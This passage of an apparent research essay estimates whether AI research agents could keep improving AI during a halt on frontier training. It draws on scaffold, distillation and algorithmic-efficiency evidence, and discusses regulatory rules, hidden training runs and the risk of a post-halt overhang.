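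Systems that combine scaffolds with training also provide indirect evidence. *SIA* (2026) describes one that edits its scaffold until the gains level off and then updates the model's weights. A strict halt would rule out the weight updates.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured a different kind of levelling off, in which an agent revises its answers to coding tasks without changing its scaffold. Claude Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But the tasks still unsolved were the harder ones, and human programmers' changes shrink over a session in much the same way.

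Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a more informative experiment, which they have not run. Researchers would keep one model fixed and give it progressively better scaffolds, ending with one that lets it write tools and keep them. They would then check whether the agent can solve new tasks or only the same tasks sooner.

The gains from improving software during a halt would depend heavily on the starting point. Both experiments led by Zhang began with deliberately simple agents, which left many obvious improvements to find. A frontier company would start with scaffolds its engineers had spent years refining, so they would be closer to the hand-designed grader.

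### Memory, skills and longer reasoning

A frozen model doesn't learn from its work, but an agent built on it can write notes and read them later. One of the hyperagents recorded that generation 55 had judged papers too harshly and that generation 64 was more balanced. It planned to combine the two. In an AI company, such notes could describe every failed experiment and every method found since the halt.

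A skill is a stored procedure that an agent can load when needed. Lin and colleagues describe a data-processing task on which Opus 4.6 left out a necessary filter and scored 0.67. With a skill that listed the right steps, it scored 1.0. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 had each written such a skill, and both skills listed the same steps.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* describes a 2026 system in which a frozen GPT-5.6 Sol can rewrite all the code that runs the agent and keeps notes on the changes alongside the code.

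With notes and skills, unlike with training, the model has to find the right one, read it and follow it every time, and reading uses computing power. Strong models opened the relevant skills about 96% of the time in Lin and colleagues' tests, so finding them may not be a serious problem for frontier models. It is much less clear whether a frozen model can use thousands of pages of new research as well as a model trained on them.

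A company can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, or have it attempt a task many times. This needs no new weights, but it uses chips that could otherwise run more copies of the model. Most of the benefit is available on the first day of the halt, and it grows later only if inference gets cheaper or the agents get better at using the extra time.

Repeated attempts help most when a reliable test can pick out the good ones. Without one, an agent might take a majority vote, which works badly when the attempts share the same mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 runs of agents built on two Claude models. On 23 of 55 coding tasks, most of the runs failed, so a vote would have failed too, and on at least one task all 30 failed.

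### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar search to improve other programs. Gemini models propose changes to code, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. The code can be part of the systems that train or run AI models. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) therefore class AlphaEvolve as modifying algorithms, separate from recursive self-improvement, which they still regard as theoretical.

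Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

During a halt, the company couldn't use the faster training code on a frontier model, but it could use the recovered computing power immediately. A frozen model could keep finding improvements that are usable during the halt, including faster code for running itself. These would mostly give the AI researchers cheaper inference or more chips.

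### Measuring scaffolds in training compute

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It is the factor by which a company would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement from a bigger training run. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than five on the relevant benchmark, and some had a gain of more than 20. The survey included fine-tuning as well as prompts, tools and scaffolds.

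The Mendel experiment allows a newer, rough comparison. With its evolved scaffold, the small Qwen model beat GPT-5's published Polyglot score, although an outside estimate puts GPT-5 at about 117 times Qwen's size. This comparison overstates the scaffold's benefit, because the search had tuned the scaffold for Polyglot and a model's size isn't the same as its training compute. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that the search hadn't used, the same scaffold raised the Qwen model's score only from 16.7% to 26.7%.

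Compute-equivalent gains therefore apply to particular tasks, and multiplying several together would usually overstate the combined gain. They also use the wrong baseline for a halt, because they mostly compare a model that uses a technique with one that doesn't, and a frontier company would already be using the best techniques it knew.

### From coding to research

Almost all these experiments measured coding. The results are relevant to AI research because much of the labour is engineering, but they provide little evidence about choosing good hypotheses or knowing when to abandon one.

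The closest evidence comes from the hyperagents, whose evolved paper reviewer predicted 71% of conference decisions correctly, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. Predicting whether a finished paper will be accepted is still quite different from deciding which paper to write.

Other tests look more like research but mix the effects of better models and better scaffolds. Clark notes in *Automating AI Research* that the best score on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Both the models and their scaffolds changed in that time, so the figures don't show how much a better scaffold alone would have raised the original model's score.

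A scaffold might fix some of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw in open-ended research. It could require an agent to test a hypothesis on a large dataset before rejecting it, or to spend its whole budget. But their second agent, which had a different model and scaffold, made nearly all the same mistakes.

Searching for better scaffolds also requires scoring many variants, which is easy for code with automatic tests but harder for research papers. Suppose a company tried 80 variants and had each write ten papers. At the $3,000 per paper that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for model use, this would cost $2.4 million, which a frontier company could easily afford, but experts would have to judge 800 papers. AI graders could do some of this work, but the search might then find agents that get higher grades without doing better research.

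### A rough value for the applied share

The growth model summarizes all this in one number, the applied share f, which is the fraction of software progress that reaches the working AI researchers during a halt. Two crude calculations give similar estimates of f.

One way to estimate f uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r, the returns to research, which they raise from 2.8 to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. These figures imply that such improvements account for 30% of software progress. Some of that is fine-tuning, which a strict halt forbids, so 0.3 is a reasonable upper value for f. If scaffolds, memory and skills account for half of the 30%, and they make research labour more productive without adding experiment compute, applying Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 lowers f to about 0.08.

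The other calculation estimates how much more productive better scaffolds could make the frozen researchers in a year. It uses the same exponent of 0.55 and the earlier estimate that the software level would reach between 3.5 and 13 in that time.

| Gain in labour productivity from scaffolds | f if the software level reaches 3.5 | f if it reaches 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1.8× | 0.26 | 0.13 |
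| 3× | 0.48 | 0.24 |

For comparison, METR's pilot found a 1.8x speed-up when people used Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. A year of work on already good scaffolds would be impressive if it matched that gain. A tripling seems unlikely, though the evidence doesn't rule it out.

A range of 0.05 to 0.3 for f seems reasonable, with 0.1 as a best guess. In the worked example with r at 1.2, an f of 0.1 raises the software level after a year only from 6.9 to 7.8. Even an f of 0.3 is far from producing runaway growth, which requires r times f to be above 1.

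If a fifth of software progress went into making inference cheaper, f would rise by another 0.11. Runaway growth would then require an r of nearly 5 at the best guess, or about 2.4 at the top of the range. The second figure is within Davidson and Houlden's range for r, so these routes could restore the loop if returns to research are high and scaffolds can still be improved a lot.

The evidence for these numbers is very weak. The 30% is based on Davidson and Houlden's judgement, the 1.8 comes from one engineering task, and no experiment has measured how much research a fixed model completes as its scaffold improves. A better estimate would need something like the experiment Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed, but with research projects instead of coding tasks.

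## Smaller training runs that a halt would permit

The low estimate of f assumes that nobody trains a better AI researcher during the halt. But a pretraining limit and a ban on frontier training would both let companies keep training smaller models. As research makes training more efficient, a run of the same permitted size produces a better model each year. Eventually a permitted run could produce a model that once required a banned run, and the self-improvement loop could resume without any run exceeding the limit.

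Smaller training runs keep the loop going only when one produces a better researcher than the frozen model, because otherwise the company has nothing better to put into its research agents. A small model that only equals the frozen one would still be useful, because it would cost less to run and the same chips could run more copies. But that is a gain in inference efficiency, and the shortage of compute for experiments would limit what the extra copies could add.

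### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose the limit is 100 times below the compute that trained the frozen model. A permitted run matches that model once training has become 100 times as efficient, which takes

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

The table gives the number of years for this limit, a looser one and a tighter one.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Limit 10× below | Limit 100× below | Limit 1,000× below |
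|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the range of 3× to 60× in an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The 1.6× figure comes from experiments with very small models.

All these rates describe years in which companies kept adding staff and chips. With a frozen workforce, the growth model predicts a slowdown. In the earlier one-year example, efficiency starts out improving ninefold a year and r is 1.2. If research effort stays constant, a hundredfold gain takes about 25 years. It takes 13 years if the freed training chips quadruple experiment compute, and six if they quadruple both labour and experiment compute. If the limit is only ten times below the frontier, the required tenfold gain takes 3.2 years, 1.7 years and about ten months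 in the same three cases.

The longer figures depend heavily on r. If r is 3.6, the 25 years shrink to about four. The longer figures also assume no hiring and no further chip purchases. A company whose research effort doubled every year would need only about 4.2 years at an r of 1.2.

Progress after the crossing depends even more on r. Suppose AI does all the research, retraining takes no time, and the freed chips quadruple both inputs. With r at 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency after the crossing takes about three and a half years, because the easy discoveries have already been made and the AI researchers are only as good as they were on the day of the halt. With r at 3.6, the crossing comes after 13 months and growth runs away about seven months later. A fixed limit could therefore delay an explosion for a very long time or for less than two years.

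### Where 3× and 60× come from

The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how quickly the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had fallen. Epoch AI lists a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64× for this figure. Ho has since conceded a serious flaw in the study, which treated all companies as having equally good software at any one time. Correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, or it could raise the estimate.

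The higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the lines gives 57× a year, while the median gives 16×.

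The individual trend lines vary implausibly widely, from about 2× to 30,000× a year, but some direct comparisons show fast progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. Overall, Scher expects 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Ho's best guess for all of training is now 10× a year, with an interval from 2× to 50×.

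Several differences in method push Scher's number up:

- The 2024 study covered only pretraining. Scher's scores include the benefits of post-training, but his compute figures mostly leave out its cost.
- Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort, so newer models got part of their score from extra inference.
- He counted distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, without adding the stronger model's training compute.
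- Developers have had more time to tune newer models to the benchmarks.

One commenter suspected that the result came from including two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which made later models look efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

A more basic difference is that Scher measured catch-up, meaning how fast the training compute needed for an existing ability falls. He distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, where developers are trying to reach an ability for the first time. Catch-up can be faster because existing models supply training data and everyone knows the goal is achievable.

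Under a halt, we can use the catch-up rate to predict when a permitted run will match the frozen model, but not when one will beat it, which is the condition for restarting the loop. A company could quickly distil the frozen model into a smaller one and then find that further progress came at the slower frontier rate. *GATE* (2025), a paper on a model of AI automation, makes the general point that distillation reproduces top abilities with little compute but does less to extend the range of abilities that AI can reach.

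Prices are also a reason for caution about the highest estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. These figures measure inference, so they aren't directly comparable to those estimates, but Scher himself takes such figures as weak evidence for a lower rate.

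### Whether small runs get the full gain

The catch-up calculation assumes that an efficiency gain is the same at every size of training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption is badly wrong for pretraining.

They tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 study implied. They trained small transformers with modern components removed, and compared them with an LSTM, the type of network that language models used before the transformer. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9× gain at small scale. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76×, still hundreds of times short of 22,000×.

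Most of the missing gain appeared when the team varied the size of the runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at one level of performance and 29× at a more demanding one. The switch to early transformers gives a 352× gain when extrapolated to the compute of a leading 2023 model. A better balance between model size and amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, gives a further 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain the team could reconstruct.

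A limit on run size would end gains of this kind. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains the same modern transformer design with more compute each year. Efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The second comparison applies to a company trying to beat a frozen transformer, so the company would need discoveries that the frozen model doesn't already contain.

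Measurements at a fixed small size give much lower rates than 3×. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small GPT-2-style model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that efficiency at this size has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or about 2.2-fold with better data included. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a separate experiment that paired published training recipes with public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year from the oldest pairing to the newest.

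At 1.6-fold a year, a limit 100 times below the frontier would hold for nearly ten years, but these experiments are not strong enough evidence to plan on that.

 

The largest runs in the podcast's experiment used 10^19 operations. A limit 100 times below the frontier runs of 2025 would still allow runs at least 10,000 times larger, and a transformer trained with that much compute already has much of its advantage. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Gundlach's group of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier, and a permitted run would probably fall between the two. The evidence for scale dependence has gaps. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of under 30 million parameters and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on data, and their study stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became important.

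Better data may even help small runs more than large ones. In the podcast's experiment, data improvements were worth 12× over the six years and better recipes only 3.7×. The podcast's explanation is that bad text wastes a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can absorb almost anything. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by training small models on different data and comparing them. A frozen workforce is good at this sort of trial and error. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and the gains from better selection are limited.

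Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a hard cap on run size would work better than people have assumed, and the case for also banning research would be weaker. This seems right for models trained from scratch. With yearly gains between 2.2× and 10×, a limit 100 times below the frontier would last about two to six years, and longer if research slowed as the growth model predicts.

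### Runs that start from the frozen model

If the halt limited only pretraining, a company could keep training the frozen model, whose weights it already has, instead of starting from scratch.

Fine-tuning takes the least compute of any way to improve the frozen model, and a limit on pretraining wouldn't cover it. Scher believes that for the vast majority of the models in his data, all post-training combined took less than a tenth of the compute of pretraining. During a halt, a company could fine-tune the frozen model on records of successful research projects, or on descriptions of methods found since the halt. The model would then have some of that knowledge in its weights instead of having to look it up in notes. It is unclear how much better this would make the model at research, because the gains in the 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues were measured on particular benchmarks.

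Reinforcement learning has a much stronger record. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its flagship models improved through post-training alone. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, the gain from the early reasoning models was roughly equal to the gain from using ten times as much pretraining compute.

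This is the best evidence against a limit that covers only pretraining, because a company under such a limit could have made all of that progress legally.

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute compared with pretraining, but its share has grown. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model. Cursor had scaled up the reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base. This is only one company's coding model, and the leading companies publish too little for anyone to calculate their shares. Where the share is this high, a rule that counts only pretraining misses more than half of the training compute.

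Counting operations can also make reinforcement learning look smaller than it is. The model spends much of its training time generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that reinforcement learning gets 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as long as pretraining to perform the same number of operations on the same chips.

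How much reinforcement learning adds is disputed. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes most of the recent improvement to models using more computing power for each answer. If so, a company would have to pay for much of the gain again every time it used the model, so a frozen workforce would have fewer copies. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much today's base models could improve with more reinforcement learning.

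Distillation trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. At that ratio, distilling a frontier model would fit under a limit set at 10% of frontier training compute but exceed one set at 1%, though later methods may need less compute.

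Plain distillation doesn't produce a better researcher than the teacher. During a halt, it would mainly make each copy cheaper and faster to run, which would strengthen the feedback loop that runs through inference. But a company could go further by letting the frozen model work on each problem for a long time, keeping only the answers that pass a test, and training the student on those. The student might then quickly solve problems that took the teacher a long time. This works best where a reliable test exists, as in coding, and may do little to improve the student's choice of research questions.

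In continual learning, a model would keep updating its weights from its own work, much as an employee learns on the job. Each update would be separate from pretraining and could be tiny by comparison, so neither a limit on pretraining nor a limit on the size of a single run would restrict it. Continual learning would also be the most direct way to repair the loop, because a discovery could improve the AIs doing the research within days, without waiting for a new model. There is little public evidence on how much it would improve a frontier model, and many small updates can damage abilities the model already had.

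In the growth model, these routes raise f. The earlier upper value of 0.3 included all improvements after pretraining, but Davidson and Houlden made that estimate before reinforcement learning took up such a large share of compute. Under a pretraining limit, f could well be higher than 0.3. If f is 0.5, any r above 2 is enough for runaway growth.

### Tightening the rule

Regulators could lower the limit each year to keep pace with efficiency, but it would be hard to know by how much. Over three years, the limit would have to become 27 times lower if efficiency rose 3× a year, and 216,000 times lower if it rose 60× a year. Regulators who cut too slowly would allow runs that produce models better than the frozen one, while cutting too fast would ban harmless work. Josephson expects improvements that help at every scale to make such thresholds increasingly hard to define.

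A falling limit would soon restrict ordinary research. If it started at 10^24 operations, the figure in a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and fell tenfold a year, it would be 10^19 after five years. At the chip speeds Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, a single modern AI chip performs that many operations in 8 to 19 hours. University groups would need permission for student projects, and so would anyone training a model for weather forecasts or medical scans. Barnett would allow runs aimed at narrow, safe domains, but inspectors would then have to verify each run's purpose.

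Another option is to count the base model's compute towards the total. Any further training of the frozen model, however small, would then break the limit, because its pretraining already exceeds it. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and continual learning. Companies could still post-train smaller models up to the limit.

It handles distillation less well. If the teacher model's training compute counts toward the student's total, then a small company that trains a customer-service model on a frontier model's answers breaks the rule, and arguably so does anyone who trains on web pages that AI wrote. If the teacher's compute doesn't count, distillation remains available. Scher notes that public information often doesn't reveal whether a model is distilled, so inspectors would need access to the training data.

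Directly banning the post-training of frontier models has much the same effect as counting the base model, and the same drawbacks. Companies use post-training to correct models' faults, teach them to refuse newly discovered kinds of misuse, and adapt them for customers. Safety researchers use it to test whether a training method makes a capable model more honest. A halt meant to give safety research more time would therefore stop some of that research on the models where it matters most.

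An exemption could soften this, for instance by allowing training for approved purposes with up to 1% of the base model's compute. That limit would rule out reinforcement learning on the scale that Cursor reported. But developers could do more with the same allowance each year as post-training became more efficient, so the allowance would have to shrink too.

### Small hidden runs

Each of these rules works only on the runs that inspectors know about. Frontier pretraining is hard to hide because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, by Barnett's estimate. Smaller runs are easier to hide. At a quarter of peak speed, 1,000 chips can finish a run of 10^24 operations in about 47 days. Once training is 100 times as efficient, ten chips can produce an equally capable model in the same time.

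Someone with a copy of the frozen weights needs even less compute, because most of the training is already done. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

Distributed training, which spreads one run over several small clusters, would weaken the rules further. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers. Each is more intrusive than the last, and all of them would burden honest users.

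Hidden runs also weaken the three rules in different ways. A falling limit depends on regulators knowing how efficient training has become, but a secret project has no reason to publish its methods. Counting the base model's compute requires an accurate history of each set of weights, which a cheat can falsify. A ban on post-training gives a cheat the most to gain, because competitors that obey it make no progress.

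To restart the loop, a hidden model would have to do research, and a handful of chips can run only a few copies of it, far fewer than the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had at work in August. The more serious risk is that a large company secretly trains an improved model and runs it in its own data centre in place of the frozen one. Inference would still be legal, so the amount of computing wouldn't reveal the swap. Inspectors would have to check that the weights in use were the approved ones. Barnett describes research on ways to do this, but says that chip monitoring must get beyond prototypes before it could withstand a determined state.

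## Research that waits for training to resume

A strict halt stops companies from using most of what their researchers discover, but the companies keep the discoveries. Staff and frozen agents would accumulate methods that nobody had tried in a frontier model, and the first training run after the halt could use all of them. If so, the halt would only postpone recursive self-improvement, and it might make the return more abrupt. People who debate AI policy call this stored-up potential an overhang.

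### How a restart differs from growth during the halt

The earlier estimates of lasting delay assumed that all the stored research takes effect on the day training resumes, so the AI researchers improve by several ordinary steps at once. The stored gains determine the level at which the loop restarts, but they did not speed up the research that produced them.

The jump can't put the company ahead of where it would have been without a halt. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, progress after a one-year halt follows its old path about eight months late. At any software level, it is as fast as it would have been without the halt. Only the first step is sudden, because nobody has built or used the models in between.

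For progress to be faster than the old path at the same level, something outside that model must have grown during the halt. The obvious candidate is the supply of chips. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that pauses while its computing keeps growing. The scenario covers the 18 months that AI would need, at full speed, to get from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything. Compute quadruples each year, which doubles the company's capacity for research. If a milestone would have arrived in month t₀, a pause that starts in month z and lasts d months moves it to month t:

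2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

The last term is the research capacity that the company missed while it waited. That amount is fixed and the company's capacity keeps growing, so the company makes up the missed amount faster and faster. A 12-month pause at the start delays the next milestone by 12 months but the last one by only about five, because the company covers in 11 months what would have taken 18.

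Gan's company discovers nothing during this pause, so all of the catching up comes from chips. A company whose researchers had kept working would also have new methods.

### What fills the store and what limits it

Chips add to the store in two ways. A company that keeps buying them can afford a larger first run, and better chips make a run of any given size cheaper, as Calero points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*

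Companies can also stockpile training data. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project worries that companies would generate this data in advance even under a pause that let them use their chips only to serve customers. A halt that allowed research would make this easier. Agents running on frozen models could work day and night for years, writing practice problems, checking solutions and building environments for reinforcement learning.

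How much of the store would work is less certain, because companies normally learn what helps a large model from a series of ever larger runs. Without those runs, the store would include some methods that fail in a large model. The research group AI Impacts, in *Cruxes for overhang*, expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the company did one of 10^27 a year earlier, though it doesn't know how much better. The store would also lack methods that only a large model could have revealed. Calero thinks that training models to reason would not have worked meaningfully at the scale of GPT-2, however much computing researchers had used.

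Methods that work separately may not work together. Suppose one discovery halves the cost of training by removing repetitive text, and another halves it by teaching the model to skip such text. Using both saves little more than using one. Other pairs may conflict, for instance if a data recipe works only with the old model design. A company that trains a new model every few months finds these problems a few at a time, but after a three-year halt it might have to look for them among hundreds of untested changes. The first run would probably leave out many of those changes, and the next few would partly serve to test them. That would spread the jump over several runs, though a company with enough chips could do them in quick succession.

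The store also fills more slowly as the halt goes on, because the easy discoveries come first and the workforce doesn't improve. Money and people may become scarcer too. AI Impacts notes that progress supports further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talented staff and user data. A company under a halt would still earn money from its existing models, but investors and researchers might lose interest once the frontier stopped advancing.

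A long enough slowdown could even slow progress in chips. Calero distinguishes a six-month pause, during which hardware improves as usual, from limits that last five years. Weaker demand over five years would leave chipmakers with less experience and smaller economies of scale, so chips would improve more slowly. But AI companies are short of computing power today, and demand might stay above supply even under a slowdown. Calero doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

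### Whether progress would catch up

According to AI Impacts, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and if progress can then catch up to where it would have been without the limit. If the limit is stable and nobody can evade it, the overhang is irrelevant because nobody can use it.

A training halt could end suddenly. The rule might expire without renewal, or a court might strike it down. A government alarmed by a rival's breakthrough, as the United States was by the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, might also repeal it. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

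AI Impacts describes two extremes for the second condition. After a pause, companies might jump straight to where they would have been without it, or they might resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so that a two-year pause delays them by two full years. To judge which is closer, AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, size was the main obstacle, and a company with enough chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, the company would also need know-how. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two extremes but says it doesn't know where.

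If research continues during a training halt, AI progress would catch up more fully after training resumes, because much of the know-how keeps accumulating. The catch-up would still be incomplete, since some lessons come only from large training runs. A commenter in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* likewise suggests that progress after a slowdown may catch up gradually and only in part.

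*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked at technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines, and found that overhangs are uncommon. Land speed records partly caught up after a gap, but the fast progress didn't last. The US navy between the world wars was somewhat similar, though for different reasons. These cases are a poor match for a training halt, however. One participant in the discussion had in mind a technology that gets very little effort while development is stopped, whereas AI companies could keep tens of thousands of agents working throughout.

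### Time in the critical period

If progress does catch up, at least partly, whether this makes the halt harmful depends on when it happens. Calero's argument relies on a critical window, a range of capability just short of the dangerous one, where preparation is most useful. In that window, safety researchers can experiment on models much like the ones they fear, and AI can help them most. A good slowdown would therefore lengthen the time AI spends there.

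A six-month pause that ends before the window opens will at best delay the window without lengthening it. If there is an overhang, capabilities "snap back", growing faster than they would have without the pause. If this happens during the window, the pause has reduced the time available. The loss is greater after a longer pause and smaller if the window is still far off when the pause ends, because the overhang then has time to run down. Calero concludes that a slowdown should begin before the window and continue through it.

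*We're Not Ready* raises a similar worry about a temporary ban on large training runs that doesn't restrict algorithms, post-training or chip supply. When such a ban ends, progress could be far faster than usual and the international race fiercer. This could happen, for example, if the public feels that the people who asked for the pause had "cried wolf".

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that arguments of this kind take for granted that someone knows the level at which danger begins, that the stored gains would carry AI past it in one step, and that lessons from models below that level still apply above it. The first assumption is a problem for any advice to wait for the window. Calero accepts that people may not recognise the window even from inside it, and therefore wants limits that governments can tighten or loosen. But the same uncertainty means that a halt called "too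 early" might turn out to be well timed.

Gan even finds a case where catching up lowers the risk. The model separates the risk from each month spent running a capable AI from the risk of each advance to a stronger one. A company that passes quickly through the later levels spends fewer months running dangerous models. In the scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company waits with a dangerous model already running.

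This result holds only if the danger of an advance depends on its size, not its speed. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if danger grows more than proportionally with speed. That seems quite possible for the first run after a long halt, because it would skip several generations of models that people could otherwise have tested.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) asks what a delay has to achieve to be worthwhile. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that even if restraint works perfectly, each year of delay has a downside, because safe superintelligence might have prevented other disasters and many ordinary deaths. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1% and the average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%. On those figures, another year is worthwhile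 if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though maybe not for decades.

Carlsmith counts overhangs among the ways real-world restraint could do harm, because a society might face built-up progress it hadn't adapted to. He is more worried about concentrated power and about losing ground to authoritarian states, but still favours serious efforts to make restraint possible. The test implies that the time gained from a training halt is valuable only if the gains in safety exceed the losses from stored capability research.

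### Restarting in steps

An overhang is most dangerous if all limits end on the same day. Carlsmith warns against picturing a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers limits that apply again at each new stage, so that a developer would have to show the next stage was safe enough before starting it. AI Impacts similarly recommends a gradually rising ceiling, or safety audits of training runs, rather than a ceiling that ends all at once. The AI Futures Project treats a full pause as a stopgap until rules for resuming are ready.

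Capping the first training runs after a halt at the compute used for the frozen model would not make the gains from research done during the halt arrive gradually, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Regulators would need to set the first limit lower, or test the resulting model's abilities before allowing the next run.

Gan's model suggests another way to control the restart, which is to cap the share of compute a company can use for capability research. A company that resumes a year late can match its original pace with one eighth of its compute instead of half. A cap at one eighth would therefore remove the extra speed due to chips. If the company also had a store of new methods, the cap would have to be lower.

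The time and the spare chips could go to safety research. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the purpose of slowing down is to give risk prevention time to keep up. In Gan's scenario, a company puts all its compute into safety for a year, then follows its old path again while spending all leftover compute on safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months. The 2% also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan fitted that value to the AI Futures Project's judgements. Safety research may also add to the store of research waiting for training to resume, because the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work.

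Governments could instead try to prevent unused research from accumulating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement that restricts dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. The chips would still exist, and the AI Futures Project compares them to "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. It proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Carlsmith mentions a related idea, in which countries deliberately build approved data centres where their rivals could attack them if cooperation broke down.

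### Results that reach people outside the halt

Anyone outside the halt who obtains the stored methods and has enough chips can train with them without waiting for the halt to end. Reproducing a trained model takes a huge training run, but a method may fit in a few pages of notes, and staff can remember it. Carlsmith points out that better algorithms help the owners of hidden chips only if they have access to those algorithms. Leaks would provide that access.

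The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If the United States halted only training, China would have no better American models to distil but could still use new American algorithms, so it might need less than a year. The project also considers American companies far from secure against theft by a foreign state.

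The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the research they do with compute set aside for safety, so that they gain no private advantage by passing off capability research as safety research. But publishing also gives any capability gains to people outside the halt. The project therefore suggests setting aside about 5% of a company's compute at first, and raising the share to perhaps 25% only if the published work yields little capability progress. Companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design.

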